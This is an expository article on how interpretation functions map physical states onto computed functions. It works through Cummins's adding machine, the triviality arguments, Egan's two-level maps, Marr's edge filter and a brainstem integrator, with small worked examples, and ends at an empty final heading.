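# Interpretation functions in computational explanation: how the states of a physical system are mapped onto the functions and sub-functions it is said to compute

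## What a computational explanation claims, and why it needs a map

In the philosophy of computation, an interpretation function maps the physical states of a system to the abstract items, such as numbers or truth values, that those states stand for. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and engineers rely on such maps, usually without writing them down, whenever they say that a physical object computes something. For example, they may say that a pocket calculator adds, that a patch of brainstem integrates a velocity signal, or that an artificial neural network checks whether two inputs match.

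In *Interpretational Semantics* (1989), the philosopher Robert Cummins begins his account of adding machines with the problem that makes a map necessary. A machine adds if the plus function describes it, and plus relates numbers to numbers. But a calculator has keys, transistors and a display with segments that light up, and numbers are not states or events in any physical object. Cummins answers that a calculator can contain numerals, which are physical conditions that represent numbers, and that it deals with numbers only through them.

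A display that reads 101 stands for a hundred and one on a shop calculator and for five on a device that works in binary. The lit segments have the same shape in both cases, so anyone who says that a device adds has already chosen one reading of its display. The interpretation function specifies that reading for every state that matters.

The same gap exists wherever scientists explain behaviour by computation. *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (Egan, 2017) collects cases from the study of minds and brains. In one, Gallistel explains how the Tunisian desert ant finds its way home by proposing that it computes the displacement vector from its current position to its nest. The ant's nervous system contains neurons, not vectors, so if the explanation is right, some states of those neurons must stand for vectors. A complete version of the explanation would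 include the map from those states to the vectors.

Saying that the ant computes means that the calculation happens in the ant, which is a stronger claim than saying that a computer could simulate the ant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes the two claims using the examples of rocks, rivers and ecosystems. Scientists can write programs that predict how a river will behave, but that does not mean that the river computes anything.

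### The basic terms

A mathematical function pairs each argument (or group of arguments) with exactly one value. Addition, for example, pairs (3, 4) with 7. The function is only this pairing and doesn't include a method for finding the value.

Composing two functions means using the output of one as the input to the other. For example, doubling and then adding one turns 5 into 10 and then 10 into 11. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit built only from XNOR gates, which take two binary digits and output 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. The circuit has four input digits. The first gate takes one pair of them, the second takes the other pair, and the third takes the outputs of the first two. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first gate outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so the third outputs 0. Across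 all sixteen possible inputs, the circuit outputs 1 exactly when the number of 1s in the input is even. So the function that the whole circuit computes has a short description that doesn't mention XNOR.

A state is a condition a system can be in at a given moment, such as a light switch being up. "Up" covers many exact positions of the lever, and most states discussed in this field similarly cover many exact physical conditions.

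An algorithm is a finite procedure of definite steps for working out a function's value. One example is the school method of adding two numerals column by column from the right, carrying where necessary. A function usually has several algorithms. To check whether a string of four digits has an even number of 1s, one can compare digits in pairs, as the circuit does, or count the 1s and see whether the total is even.

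A program, such as a few lines of Python, is an algorithm written in a language that some machine can execute. Cummins uses the word more loosely in his 1975 article *Functional analysis*, where he calls a set of activities "programmed" if a program or flow chart could specify their organisation. In this sense, an assembly line also follows a program.

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states, a set of possible inputs, and a transition table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. Some automata also produce outputs, and some take no input at all and simply pass from state to state. Here is the table for an automaton that reads binary digits one at a time and keeps track of whether it has met an even or an odd number of 1s:

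| Current state | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

If the automaton starts in Even and reads 1, 1, 0, 1, it moves to Odd, Even, Even and finally Odd. If we read Even as 1 and Odd as 0, the automaton gives the same results as the XNOR circuit on every string of four digits, though it computes them differently.

A physical system implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out. For example, suppose a lamp has a push button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. We can divide time into beats and map a beat with a press to the input 1, a beat without a press to the input 0, "off" to the state Even, and "on" to the state Odd. Under that map, the lamp implements the automaton in the table. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) states the central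 idea in general form, which is that the causal relations among the physical states have to mirror the formal relations among the states of the automaton. He argues that a satisfactory definition needs more than this, and much of the later debate concerns what else it needs.

The last term is the counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the lamp starts off and someone presses the button on the first, second and fourth beats. The lamp ends up on. If nobody had pressed on the second beat, it would have ended up off. Counterfactuals matter because the record of what happened on one occasion may be the same for a working system and a broken one. A lamp with a loose wire might flicker at the right moments one evening and leave the same record as a lamp that responds to its button. The two lamps differ in what they would have done if someone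 had pressed at other times.

### Marr's levels and the places where they join

The vision scientist David Marr gave the field its standard way of dividing a computational explanation into parts. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he distinguished four nearly independent levels of description for the central nervous system: the nature of the computation, the algorithm, the commitment of that algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware in which those mechanisms exist. By 1982 he had reduced these to three, and most authors use the three-level version. Egan calls the levels computational, algorithmic and implementational.

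For a calculator, the computational level describes what the device computes, which is sums. Marr also included at this level the reasons why the function suits the task, which for a biological system include facts about its surroundings. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents numbers and the steps it takes to add them, perhaps strings of binary digits and a carrying procedure. The implementational level covers the transistors and the voltages across them. The levels are fairly independent. A child with a pencil can follow the same carrying procedure as a circuit, and an engineer can build a circuit that adds by some other procedure.

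This scheme needs two maps. The first links the hardware to the algorithm by specifying which voltages count as the digit 0 and which as the digit 1. The second links the algorithm to the function by specifying which strings of digits represent which numbers. Applied in sequence, they take voltages to numbers and so form an interpretation function for the calculator's inputs and outputs.

The two rules can be chosen independently. An engineer can let the high voltage stand for either 1 or 0 and use ordinary binary numerals in both cases. Once the engineer has assigned digits to the voltages, they can still choose the numeral system. The string 00010010 is eighteen in plain binary and twelve in binary-coded decimal, which many pocket calculators use and which gives each decimal digit its own group of four binary digits.

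When an explanation mentions steps, the map must cover inner states as well as inputs and outputs. Adding by carrying produces intermediate results, the carries, which appear on neither the keys nor the display. Suppose one calculator carries, while another looks up each answer in a huge table of ready-made sums. Over the range of the table, the two give identical displays for identical key presses. Someone who says that the first adds by carrying is claiming that some state inside it stands for the carry and affects the next column as a carry should.

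### How the question arose

The mathematical theory of computation dates from the 1930s, when Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others gave exact definitions of what an algorithm can compute. Turing used an imaginary device, now called the Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this theory concerns abstract objects and leaves open what it takes for a physical system to carry out one of the computations it defines. Mathematicians don't need to settle that question, but it became a problem when philosophers began to use the theory to say what minds are.

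Hilary Putnam did so in the 1960s, with the view now called machine functionalism. In *The nature of mental states* (1967, reprinted in 1975), he proposed that being in pain is a functional state of a whole organism, meaning a state identified by its place in a machine table. His tables resemble the one above, except that they give the probability of each next state and each motor output for every combination of state and sensory input. One of his reasons was that very different animals can be in the same mental state. An octopus and a mammal can both be hungry, and they could share a table, or the relevant part of one, though their brains may well have no physical state in common that one could identify with hunger.

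This view depends heavily on what it takes for a physical system to have a given table. On Putnam's account, which philosophers now call the simple mapping account, a system has a table if it has distinct states that are related to one another, and to its inputs and outputs, as the table specifies. This condition is easy to meet. Putnam saw from the start that one system could meet it for many tables, and he remarked in a parenthesis that "everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some Description", but in 1967 he treated this as harmless.

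Cummins came to the subject from the theory of explanation. In 1975 he described functional analysis, which explains a complex capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities organised in the right way. *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (Cummins, 1983) applied his ideas about explanation to human abilities such as calculating and speaking a language. He presented the interpretation account in 1989, with the adding machine as its central example. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) considers Cummins perhaps the first philosopher to set out explicitly to say what computation in a physical system is. Earlier writers had mostly taken the notion for granted while developing theories of mind.

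Meanwhile, Putnam had turned against his own theory. In an appendix to a 1988 book, he offered a proof that every ordinary open system, including a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. In 1992, John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor Wordstar. These are the best-known triviality arguments, so called because if they are sound, the claim that something computes is trivially true. Chalmers points out that if implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, and a rock implements every automaton, then the rock has a mind. Anyone who finds that absurd must either deny that implementing the right automaton is enough or find something wrong with the proof. Chalmers took the second course. Most work on the subject since then has proposed ways to rule out bad maps, whether by conditions on causes and counterfactuals or by requirements on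 what the states represent or what the parts of the system are for.

The question has recently come back in research on artificial neural networks. Investigators in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, often propose that some pattern of activity inside a network stands for a variable in an algorithm. This is a proposal about an interpretation function, and researchers can test it in ways that are not possible with brains. They can record every unit in a network while it performs a task and set any unit to any value. Geiger and colleagues observe that only the amount of computation the tools require limits this access. They also warn that investigators will be able to find more representations if the rules for acceptable maps are looser, a danger the older debate gives reason to expect.

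### Three questions about the map

Both the older debate and the newer one center on how to define the map for inputs and outputs, so that "this device adds" is a definite claim that could be false, and how to extend the map to internal states once an explanation mentions steps. The XNOR circuit and the even-or-odd automaton give the same output for every input, so a claim that a given device works like the circuit has to be about the states in between. Someone has to specify which states those are and what each one stands for.

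Philosophers disagree about whether facts about a system, such as its wiring, history or use, make one map the correct one. The lamp, for example, implements the even-or-odd automaton if "off" stands for Even and "on" for Odd. If we swap the two labels, the lamp still follows the table at every press, but a lamp that starts off now starts in Odd and gives the opposite answer to every string of digits.

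## Interpreting inputs and outputs: the adding machine

The map is easiest to build for inputs and outputs, because anyone can observe them. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins builds it for a machine with number keys and keys for plus, equals and clearing the display. He treats a sequence of key presses as one input and writes it (C, N, +, M, =), meaning clear, first number, plus, second number, equals. The output, D, is the state of the display afterwards.

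The machine's wiring links each such sequence of key presses to one display. This pairing is the machine's physical function, g. Its arguments are key presses and its values are patterns of lit segments, so it involves no numbers. In Cummins's terms, a system satisfies a function when the function's arguments and values are states of the system. Shagrir adds that the link must be causal, meaning that the input i sets off a process that ends in the output o exactly when g(i) = o. Nearly everything satisfies some function in this sense. A set mousetrap satisfies one that maps being tripped to snapping shut, and Shagrir's examples include stomachs, planets and washing machines.

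No machine can satisfy plus, since plus relates numbers. An adding machine instantiates plus instead, which means that it satisfies a function g that we can interpret as plus. Cummins gives four conditions for this:

1. We can interpret the key presses (or the internal states they cause) as numbers.
2. We can interpret the displays (or the internal states that cause them) as numbers.
3. The device causally links sequences of presses to displays.
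4. If presses that stand for n and m were to occur, a display that stands for n + m would normally follow.

Condition 4 is a counterfactual, so it covers sums that nobody will ever enter, and the word "normally" allows for failures such as a flat battery. None of the conditions specifies how the machine gets from the keys to the display. Cummins reserves "compute" for systems that produce their outputs by executing the steps of a program, so he says that the mousetrap satisfies its function without computing it.

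### The Tower Bridge diagram

Cummins draws these relations in a diagram that reminds him of Tower Bridge in London, which has two towers, a roadway between them and a high walkway above the roadway. For the sum 3 + 4, the diagram looks like this:

```
target function +:        (3, 4)   ----------->   7
                             ^                    ^
                             | I                  | I
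                             |                    |
physical function g:    C 3 + 4 =  ----------->  display "7"
```

The adding machine satisfies a physical function g, which maps sequences of button presses to displays. The interpretation function I maps each sequence of presses to a pair of numbers and each display to a single number. Under this interpretation, the machine instantiates the target function, plus.

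There are two routes from the bottom left corner to the top right. We can run the machine, get the display "7" and interpret it as seven. Or we can interpret the presses first, as the pair (3, 4), and then add. If the machine works, we arrive at seven both ways. Mathematicians say that a diagram commutes when all its routes between two corners agree, and the requirement that this one should do so for every input is the commuting condition:

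g(x) = y if and only if f(I(x)) = I(y)

The machine goes from input x to output y exactly when the target function f maps what x represents to what y represents.

The "if and only if" makes this a little stricter than it looks. Suppose the displays "7" and "07" both stand for seven. After the presses for 3 + 4, the condition would require the machine to show both, since both stand for the right answer, but it can show only one. Anyone applying the condition must therefore decide beforehand which displays count as the same state. The condition is looser for inputs. Pressing 0 and then 3 can stand for three, just as pressing 3 alone does, provided that the same display follows.

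Strictly speaking, no real calculator meets the condition for plus. On a calculator with eight digits, 99,999,999 + 1 produces an error message or a wrong number. We can either narrow the target function to the sums that fit on the display, or keep plus as the target and say that the machine fits it imperfectly, which Cummins's account allows.

### How far the structure fixes the map

With an ordinary calculator we already know what the keys and the display stand for, so it is hard to see how much work the commuting condition does by itself. It is easier to see with a tiny device whose states have no familiar meaning. Suppose it has two dials, each of which we can set to a, b or c, and a pointer that then moves to a, b or c. This is the device's physical function, with one dial down the side and the other along the top:

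| | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **a** | a | b | c |
| **b** | b | c | a |
| **c** | c | a | b |

Suppose the target function is addition modulo 3, which adds numbers chosen from 0, 1 and 2 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 3. So 1 + 1 is 2, but 1 + 2 is 0 and 2 + 2 is 1. We want to know which letters stand for which numbers. If a letter stands for the same number wherever it appears, and different letters stand for different numbers, there are six maps to try.

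The top left entry rules out four of them. Setting both dials to a gives a, so a must stand for a number that gives itself when we add it to itself. Since 1 + 1 is 2 and 2 + 2 is 1, only 0 will do. That leaves 1 and 2 to share between b and c, and both ways of sharing them work:

| What the device does | If b is 1 and c is 2 | If b is 2 and c is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b and b give c | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 1 |
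| b and c give a | 1 + 2 = 0 | 2 + 1 = 0 |
| c and c give b | 2 + 2 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Every equation in the table is true modulo 3. The remaining entries also hold, because they all involve a, which stands for 0, and adding 0 changes nothing. Turning the dials could not show whether b is 1 or 2.

This is because addition modulo 3 has a symmetry, since swapping 1 and 2 everywhere in its table gives the same table back. Such a swap is an automorphism, a relabelling that preserves every relation among the items. Once we have one map that works, we can follow it with the symmetries of the target function to get all the one-to-one maps onto those numbers that work. The structure therefore fixes the map only up to symmetry. A similar device with five states would have four maps, because addition modulo 5 has four symmetries (counting the one that leaves everything alone).

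A second operation can settle the matter. Suppose our device also has a switch that makes it multiply modulo 3, and that with the switch on, inputs b and b give output b. Then b must be 1, because 2 × 2 is 4, which leaves a remainder of 1, not 2.

We could also read every numeral on an ordinary calculator as twice its usual value, so that 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14. This reading passes the commuting condition for every sum. A shopkeeper who adds prices in dollars on Monday and in cents on Tuesday relies on the same fact. But the doubled reading fails for multiplication, because 3 × 4 = 12 would become 6 × 8 = 24. Requiring a single reading to fit more of a device's functions therefore rules out more readings.

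### Finding out what the states stand for

The labels on a real calculator don't settle how we should interpret its keys and display, because the labels could be wrong. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins asks us to imagine that someone has labelled the buttons wrongly or crossed the wires of the display. If the labels 1 and 2 have changed places, for instance, and we press the keys labelled 1, plus, 1 and equals, the display shows "4". The machine has got this sum wrong if we go by the labels, but it gets every sum right if we take the key labelled 1 to stand for two and the key labelled 2 to stand for one.

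In such a case we have to discover what represents what by looking for a map I that satisfies the commuting condition. Cummins thinks that even the possibility of a wrong label makes his point. A label is wrong if its ordinary meaning differs from what the key means in the machine, so the key must have a meaning apart from its label.

His other example is a calculator that archaeologists dig up. They may know from documents that it is an adding machine, but they don't know how to enter a number or read an answer. They can make it run by turning a handle, but this is random fiddling until they find an interpretation under which its changes of state are additions. For the three-state device, they would find two such interpretations.

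The documents tell the archaeologists which target function to look for. Without them, the archaeologists would have to recognise addition from the pattern of inputs and outputs. Marr thought that this was possible for a shop's cash register. Shagrir summarises the case in four rules. First, buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price the same. Second, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total. Third, splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately doesn't affect the total either. Fourth, buying something and then returning it costs nothing. Marr held that these rules define addition uniquely.

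The four rules are not enough to identify ordinary addition, because the three-state device also obeys them. State a acts as zero, b and c cancel each other, and neither order nor grouping affects the result. Yet the device adds modulo 3, so it would get grocery totals wrong. The rules considerably narrow down the functions the machine might compute, but the archaeologists would also need to know how many states it has and what happens when the totals get large.

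### Representation as successful simulation

Cummins thinks that a calculator represents numbers because it adds. He grants that there is something in the natural view that its states first represent numbers and it then adds by working on those representations, but he thinks the dependence of representation on adding is more important. Once we know that g matches plus under some interpretation, there is no "further fact" to discover about whether the display "7" really represents seven. Cummins calls this kind of representation s-representation, with "s" for simulation.

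He finds the same thing in Galileo's use of geometry to study motion. If a body moves at a steady speed, the distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the time, which is also the area of a rectangle whose sides stand for speed and time. If the body starts from rest and accelerates steadily, the distance corresponds to the area of a triangle. This is another Tower Bridge, with motion as the upper span and geometry as the lower one. Galileo chose which lines and areas would stand for which quantities, but his choice couldn't make them represent motion. They do so because the areas are related by the rules of geometry in the same way that the distances are related in nature.

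A programmer can therefore intend a representation and fail to get one. Suppose someone writes a program to play bridge, with a data structure labelled "Kclubs". To an English speaker, the label means the king of clubs. But if the program is a complete failure, nothing in it behaves as the king of clubs should, and Cummins says that the data structure doesn't represent that card in the system. The fault may lie in the procedures that use the data structure, in which case the programmer could make it represent the king of clubs by repairing only those procedures. Often nobody can say whether the fault is in the procedures or in the data structure.

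Simulation comes in degrees, so s-representation does too. Cummins thinks Galileo's geometry can't fit real motion exactly, though it fits far better than its competitors did. We can say Galileo misrepresented motion slightly or that he narrowly failed to represent it. For Cummins, the two descriptions differ only in degree. Similarly, the eight-digit calculator is a very good simulation of plus, but it fails when a sum has more than eight digits.

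How good a simulation is also depends on what we compare it with. Galileo's figures represent moving bodies imperfectly but figures in Euclidean space perfectly. Cummins therefore holds that it makes no sense to ask what a state represents, or how accurately, until we specify a target function and an interpretation.

Cummins later changed his mind about error. *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins 1996) describes a chess program that is considering a move and needs a representation of the position that would result a few moves later. By mistake, it constructs a representation of a different position, which is a stalemate, and so it rejects the move. The error is that the program uses an accurate representation of the stalemate for another position. This description only works if what the representation means doesn't depend on what the program is using it for at the time. On the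 1989 account, what a symbol means is hard to separate from how it is used, because what it represents depends on the processes that use it. When the fit is bad, we can only say that the system as a whole simulates its target badly.

### When other maps also fit

A system that simulates one function also simulates many others. Cummins gives the example of Gödel numbering, which assigns a code number to every written expression. Suppose the code for "3 + 4" is 5,021 and the code for "7" is 88. The function that takes the code for any sum to the code for its answer then takes 5,021 to 88. A calculator instantiates this function as well as plus. Under the Gödel numbering, its display "7" stands for 88.

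Cummins accepts this but replies that it does no harm to the explanation of addition. A physical object can add because it satisfies a function g that we can interpret as plus, and that is still true if we can also interpret g as something else. He calls contents "cheap" but says they can still serve their purpose in the explanation. He excludes some maps by requiring that an interpretation be "direct", or simple enough that the system and not the map does the computing. But he admits that he can't define directness, and he expects many alternative interpretations to remain even with that restriction.

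I, g and plus explain the adding, even if we find another map. But this reply depends on someone having already asked about addition. If we ask what the machine's states represent without first choosing a target function, Cummins has no single answer. So "this display means seven" is short for "this display means seven under a map on which the machine adds".

That conclusion is easy to accept for a calculator but harder to accept for a mind, since most people assume there is a fact about what they are thinking of, whatever question anyone else is asking. Cummins applies his view to this kind of case by imagining a robot that picks up trash. On one interpretation, its inner workings simulate processes in its surroundings, and on another, they simulate a purely numerical function with the same structure. The robot picks up trash equally well on either interpretation, because both describe the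 same machinery.

Cummins rejects a remedy he finds in the work of the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, which is to choose the map that matches what the states are for. If "for" means that some larger computing system uses the result, then the larger system's function also needs interpreting and will have alternative interpretations of its own. If "for" refers to evolution, he argues that natural selection responds only to physical structure, and the competing maps all apply to the same structure. His point about larger systems seems right, though the larger function may rule out some maps, as multiplication did above. His argument about evolution is less convincing. If robots of this kind had spread because they picked up trash, then trash would help explain why they exist and the numerical function would not. A defender of the remedy can appeal to that difference even though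 the machinery is the same.

Other philosophers have concluded that representation requires more than a mapping. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan defines an adder much as Cummins does, by the existence of a mapping from types of physical state to numbers, but remarks that such mappings are easy to find. She reports that many theorists therefore look for a more robust relation between a mental state and what it is about, such as a causal or evolutionary one. Shagrir distinguishes matching structure from representation and mentions the well-known objection that the two can't be the same because only matching is symmetric. If the displays match the numbers, the numbers also match the displays, but nobody thinks that the number seven represents a pattern of lit segments.

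Michael Morris made a more radical criticism. He argued that the only way to pick out a class of states with a shared meaning, without already mentioning meaning, is to stipulate which states receive the same interpretation. If so, the content comes from whoever makes the stipulation and can't help to explain cognition. Cummins (1991) denied that his account makes content stipulative in *Form, interpretation, and the uniqueness of content*, and Morris (1992) defended the premise in *Beyond interpretation*.

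The three-state device gives some support to each of them. Once we have chosen addition modulo 3 as the target, four of the six maps fail, whatever else we stipulate. But there are only six maps because we assumed that a letter stands for the same number on both dials and on the pointer. Without that assumption, we could add 1 to the value of every letter on one dial and on the pointer, and the device would still add correctly. Eighteen combinations of maps would then pass instead of two. There could be a physical reason for the assumption, for example if the device can feed its result back into either dial to start another sum. If it has no such connection, the interpreter has simply decided that b on the dial and b on the pointer are the same numeral.

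## Two maps in explanations of the brain: grouping states, then assigning values

We can draw Cummins's two-level diagram of the adding machine only if we already know which physical states count as the same display. This is easy with a calculator, because its designers made the ten digits hard to confuse. It is much harder with a brain, because two patterns of nerve activity are never exactly alike and nobody knows in advance which differences matter.

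The philosopher Frances Egan deals with this by splitting the map in two. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan draws the adder with a third level in the middle:

```
numbers:                 n, m    ----------->   n + m
                          ^                       ^
                          | fI                    | fI
                          |                       |
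computational states:   s1, s2   ----------->    s3
                          ^                       ^
                          | fR                    | fR
                          |                       |
exact physical states:  p1, p2   ----------->    p3
```

The realization function, fR, groups exact physical states into computational states. Many physical states can go into one group, as when voltages of 4.8 and 4.9 both count as "high". Egan uses "interpretation function" for the upper map only, fI, which gives each computational state a number. The two maps in sequence do the job of the single map I in Cummins's diagram:

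I(p) = fI(fR(p))

The two lower arrows both describe causes, the middle one in less detail. The top arrow pairs numbers with their sum.

In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin turns the diagram into a definition. A system computes a function if we can group its physical states and match the groups one to one with the function's arguments and values, so that being in a state from an argument's group always causes the system to enter a state from the corresponding value's group.

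fR groups neural states by what they do in a cognitive process. Egan compares this to how molecular biologists pick out genes, grouping chemical structures by the proteins they help produce and ignoring many of their other chemical properties. If a theory that uses such groups of neural states is well confirmed, she thinks we should believe in them as we believe in genes. She calls them vehicles because they carry content, which is whatever we take them to stand for.

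### Why the grouping is a separate choice

A grouping can succeed or fail before anyone assigns a number. Suppose we add by pouring two jugs of water into a bucket. If we count every exact volume as a different state, we can let each volume stand for its number of litres, and the bucket adds real numbers, up to its capacity.

Now suppose we group the volumes by rounding to the nearest litre. Two jugs with 1.0 litre each fill the bucket to 2.0 litres, which is in the 2-litre group. Two jugs with 1.4 litres each are also in the 1-litre group, but they fill the bucket to 2.8 litres, which is in the 3-litre group. The same pair of grouped states leads to two different results, so the groups have no physical function for fI to interpret.

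Whole-number addition works if we fill each jug to within 0.1 litre of a whole number. The bucket is then at most 0.2 litres out, and rounding gives the right sum. The errors would build up if we used this water in further sums. Digital circuits avoid this because each component restores its output to a voltage close to the standard level for "high" or "low".

The way water adds up therefore rules out only some ways of grouping the bucket's states. The bucket adds real numbers if we treat every volume as its own state, and whole numbers if we fill the jugs carefully and round the volumes.

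The values can also vary while the grouping stays fixed. Facchin imagines a device that adds numbers from 1 to 9, then interprets its states as US presidents in order of office. Under this interpretation, 7 + 9 = 16 becomes a mapping from Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln. According to Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Egan dismisses such cases because they explain nothing. In her view, we assign numbers to describe the causal organisation behind an ability, and assigning presidents doesn't help us do that. This gives scientists a good reason to ignore the presidential interpretation, but it makes the choice of map depend partly on what they find useful.

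### Marr's edge-detecting filter

In what Egan calls a function-theoretic explanation, a scientist proposes that part of the brain computes a function that mathematicians already understand, and then explains how computing it gives the animal an ability such as seeing or reaching. One of her main examples, from Marr's theory, is an early stage of vision that helps us find the edges of things.

The input is a grid of light intensities. The function first blurs the grid with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped weighting in which the nearest points count most, so that small random speckles fade. It then applies the Laplacian, which measures how the slope of the intensity is changing at each point. If L(x, y) is the light intensity and G is the Gaussian, the output is

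∇²(G ∗ L), where ∇² = ∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y²

and ∗ stands for convolution, the operation that does the blurring.

We can show how this finds an edge with a row of eight points. The light intensity is 10 at the first four points and 20 at the last four, and it stays at those values beyond each end. To blur the row, we replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. To approximate the Laplacian, we add the two neighbours of each blurred value and subtract twice that value.

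| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Blurred | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The output is zero where the light is even, and it changes from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, where the light jumps. In 1980, Marr and Ellen Hildreth built a model that detects edges by finding these changes of sign, called zero-crossings.

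In this case, fR would group the exact physical states of cells in the early visual system by how the cells respond to light, regardless of their other differences. Marr's theory doesn't specify most of that grouping, because it doesn't describe the hardware part by part. The upper map, fI, assigns a grid of numbers to the inputs, and assigns to the outputs the numbers that the filter should calculate from that grid.

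Anyone who knows the function can predict the filter's output for images that nobody has tested. Egan also points out that the filter would compute the same function if it served hearing instead of sight, and she finds it plausible that each of the senses has such a filter. To explain seeing, we also need a fact about our surroundings. When sharp changes in intensity show up in the same place under both narrow and wide blurs, they usually correspond to something physical, such as a change in depth or lighting. In a world where light behaved differently, the same computation might be useless for seeing.

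### The integrator that holds the eyes still

Our eyes move in jumps and stay still in between. People can hold their eyes at an arbitrary position for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must store the position somehow. Egan describes a model by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung in which a network in the brainstem keeps a running total of eye movements. Brief signals for eye velocity come in, and a lasting signal for eye position goes out. Mathematicians call this integration:

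position now = starting position + ∫ velocity dt

Suppose the eyes look straight ahead and then move right at 200 degrees a second for a twentieth of a second. The total goes up by 10 degrees. If they then move left at the same speed for half as long, the total falls to 5 degrees.

Every cell in the model network connects to every other, and any of them can receive the incoming signal. The activity of the whole network can be represented as a single point in a space with one axis for each cell's activity. When the point is on a particular line through this space, it stays where it is until an incoming signal moves it off the line. It then settles back at a different place on the line, which corresponds to a different eye position. A second network reads the position and adjusts the eye muscles.

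So the cells hold the eye position only together, and fR has to treat the activity of all of them as one computational state. Then fI assigns angles to the points on the line and velocities to the incoming signals. With these maps, a physiologist who would otherwise have just a long record of bursts and steady firing can see that the network is keeping a total and predict where it will settle after any new sequence of eye movements.

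### Whether a function without its mechanism explains anything

The "new mechanist" philosophers hold that to explain what a system does, we must describe the parts that do it. In 2011 David Kaplan applied this to models, arguing that a model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities and features of organisation in the mechanism, and that the relations among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts.

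Egan argues that the integrator fails this requirement but is still a good explanation. Eye position is a variable in the model, but it corresponds to a state of the whole network rather than of any part. If the mechanists drop the demand for parts, she says, they require only that a map from physical states to the function exists.

This is an objection to the wording of Kaplan's requirement more than to the idea behind it. Seung's model describes how connected cells can hold a total, so a mechanist will find an explanation inside the network. The edge filter is a better test, because Marr gives the function without the hardware details. Mechanists say such a description is only a sketch of a mechanism and explains only to the extent that it partly specifies the mechanism.

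Egan can accept the word "sketch" and agrees that a full explanation needs the hardware, but she thinks the function already explains something by itself. Suppose a man reaches for a cup and his hand goes past it. On a model by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, the brain plans a reach by subtracting the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor could find the course to buried treasure in the same way, using the distance and direction of the ship and the treasure from the home port. The man may have missed because his brain got the subtraction wrong. We could learn which state followed which from a complete list of the physical events, but we would need the map from those states to subtraction to identify one of them as a mistake.

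Kepler's laws describe the planets mathematically, but the planets don't compute them, so a critic can ask why the filter is any different. Egan replies that, according to a function-theoretic model, the brain produces the behaviour by computing the function, whereas the solar system has no cognitive ability that calls for such an explanation. From this we know when to look for a computation, but not what the brain has that the planets lack, since the states of the planets also map onto the numbers in Kepler's laws. Egan acknowledges that the distinction would fail if, as Putnam and Searle argued, every physical system computed every function.

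### Mathematical content and the everyday gloss

Vision scientists usually say that a structure in the visual system represents something in the world, such as an edge, as well as numbers. Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, calls the numbers mathematical content and the edge cognitive content. She treats mathematical content as part of the theory, because a mechanism that computed a different function would be a different computational mechanism. She places cognitive content in a gloss, an informal commentary that connects the theory with the ability the scientist set out to explain.

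On her account, the theory itself specifies the function, the algorithm, the structures the algorithm works on, the processes that operate on those structures, and the relevant facts about the animal's normal surroundings. Marr named one structure in his theory EDGE, but he could have named it "internal structure #17". The usual name is shorthand for facts already in the theory, chiefly that the structure tends to appear when an edge is in view.

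Egan argues physical facts alone don't settle cognitive content. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies, and some state in its visual system sets off the snap. That state might represent a fly, or food, or a small dark moving thing. A biologist who studies the frog's place in its environment may prefer "fly", while one who studies how its eyes work may prefer "small dark moving thing". Egan thinks only their different purposes decide between the two.

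She also imagines a device called Visua, whose states track edges on Earth. An exact duplicate exists on another planet, where light behaves differently and the same states track shadows. The two compute the same functions by the same steps in the same hardware. A textbook for both planets could use the term "edgedows" for what the states represent, a category that covers edges and shadows. Readers on either planet would find the word unhelpful, but using it would not change the account of the mechanism.

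Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that even if we can't say exactly what the state in the animal's brain represents, it doesn't follow that it represents nothing or that our interests determine what it represents. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context, and Orlandi thinks brain states similarly get their content from the system they belong to. This is a fair criticism of the frog argument. Egan's stronger argument is that the theory doesn't need to mention edges or flies as contents to explain why an animal succeeds.

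Mistakes are a test of that claim. Facchin argues that we need cognitive content to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. Egan's treatment of ordinary illusions suggests how she could answer. In dim light, a shadow may trigger the EDGE structure even though the filter computes the same function as always. The theory explains why the structure appeared, and we call its appearance a mistake because we care whether the animal sees what is there.

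### Whether everyday content can stay out of the theory

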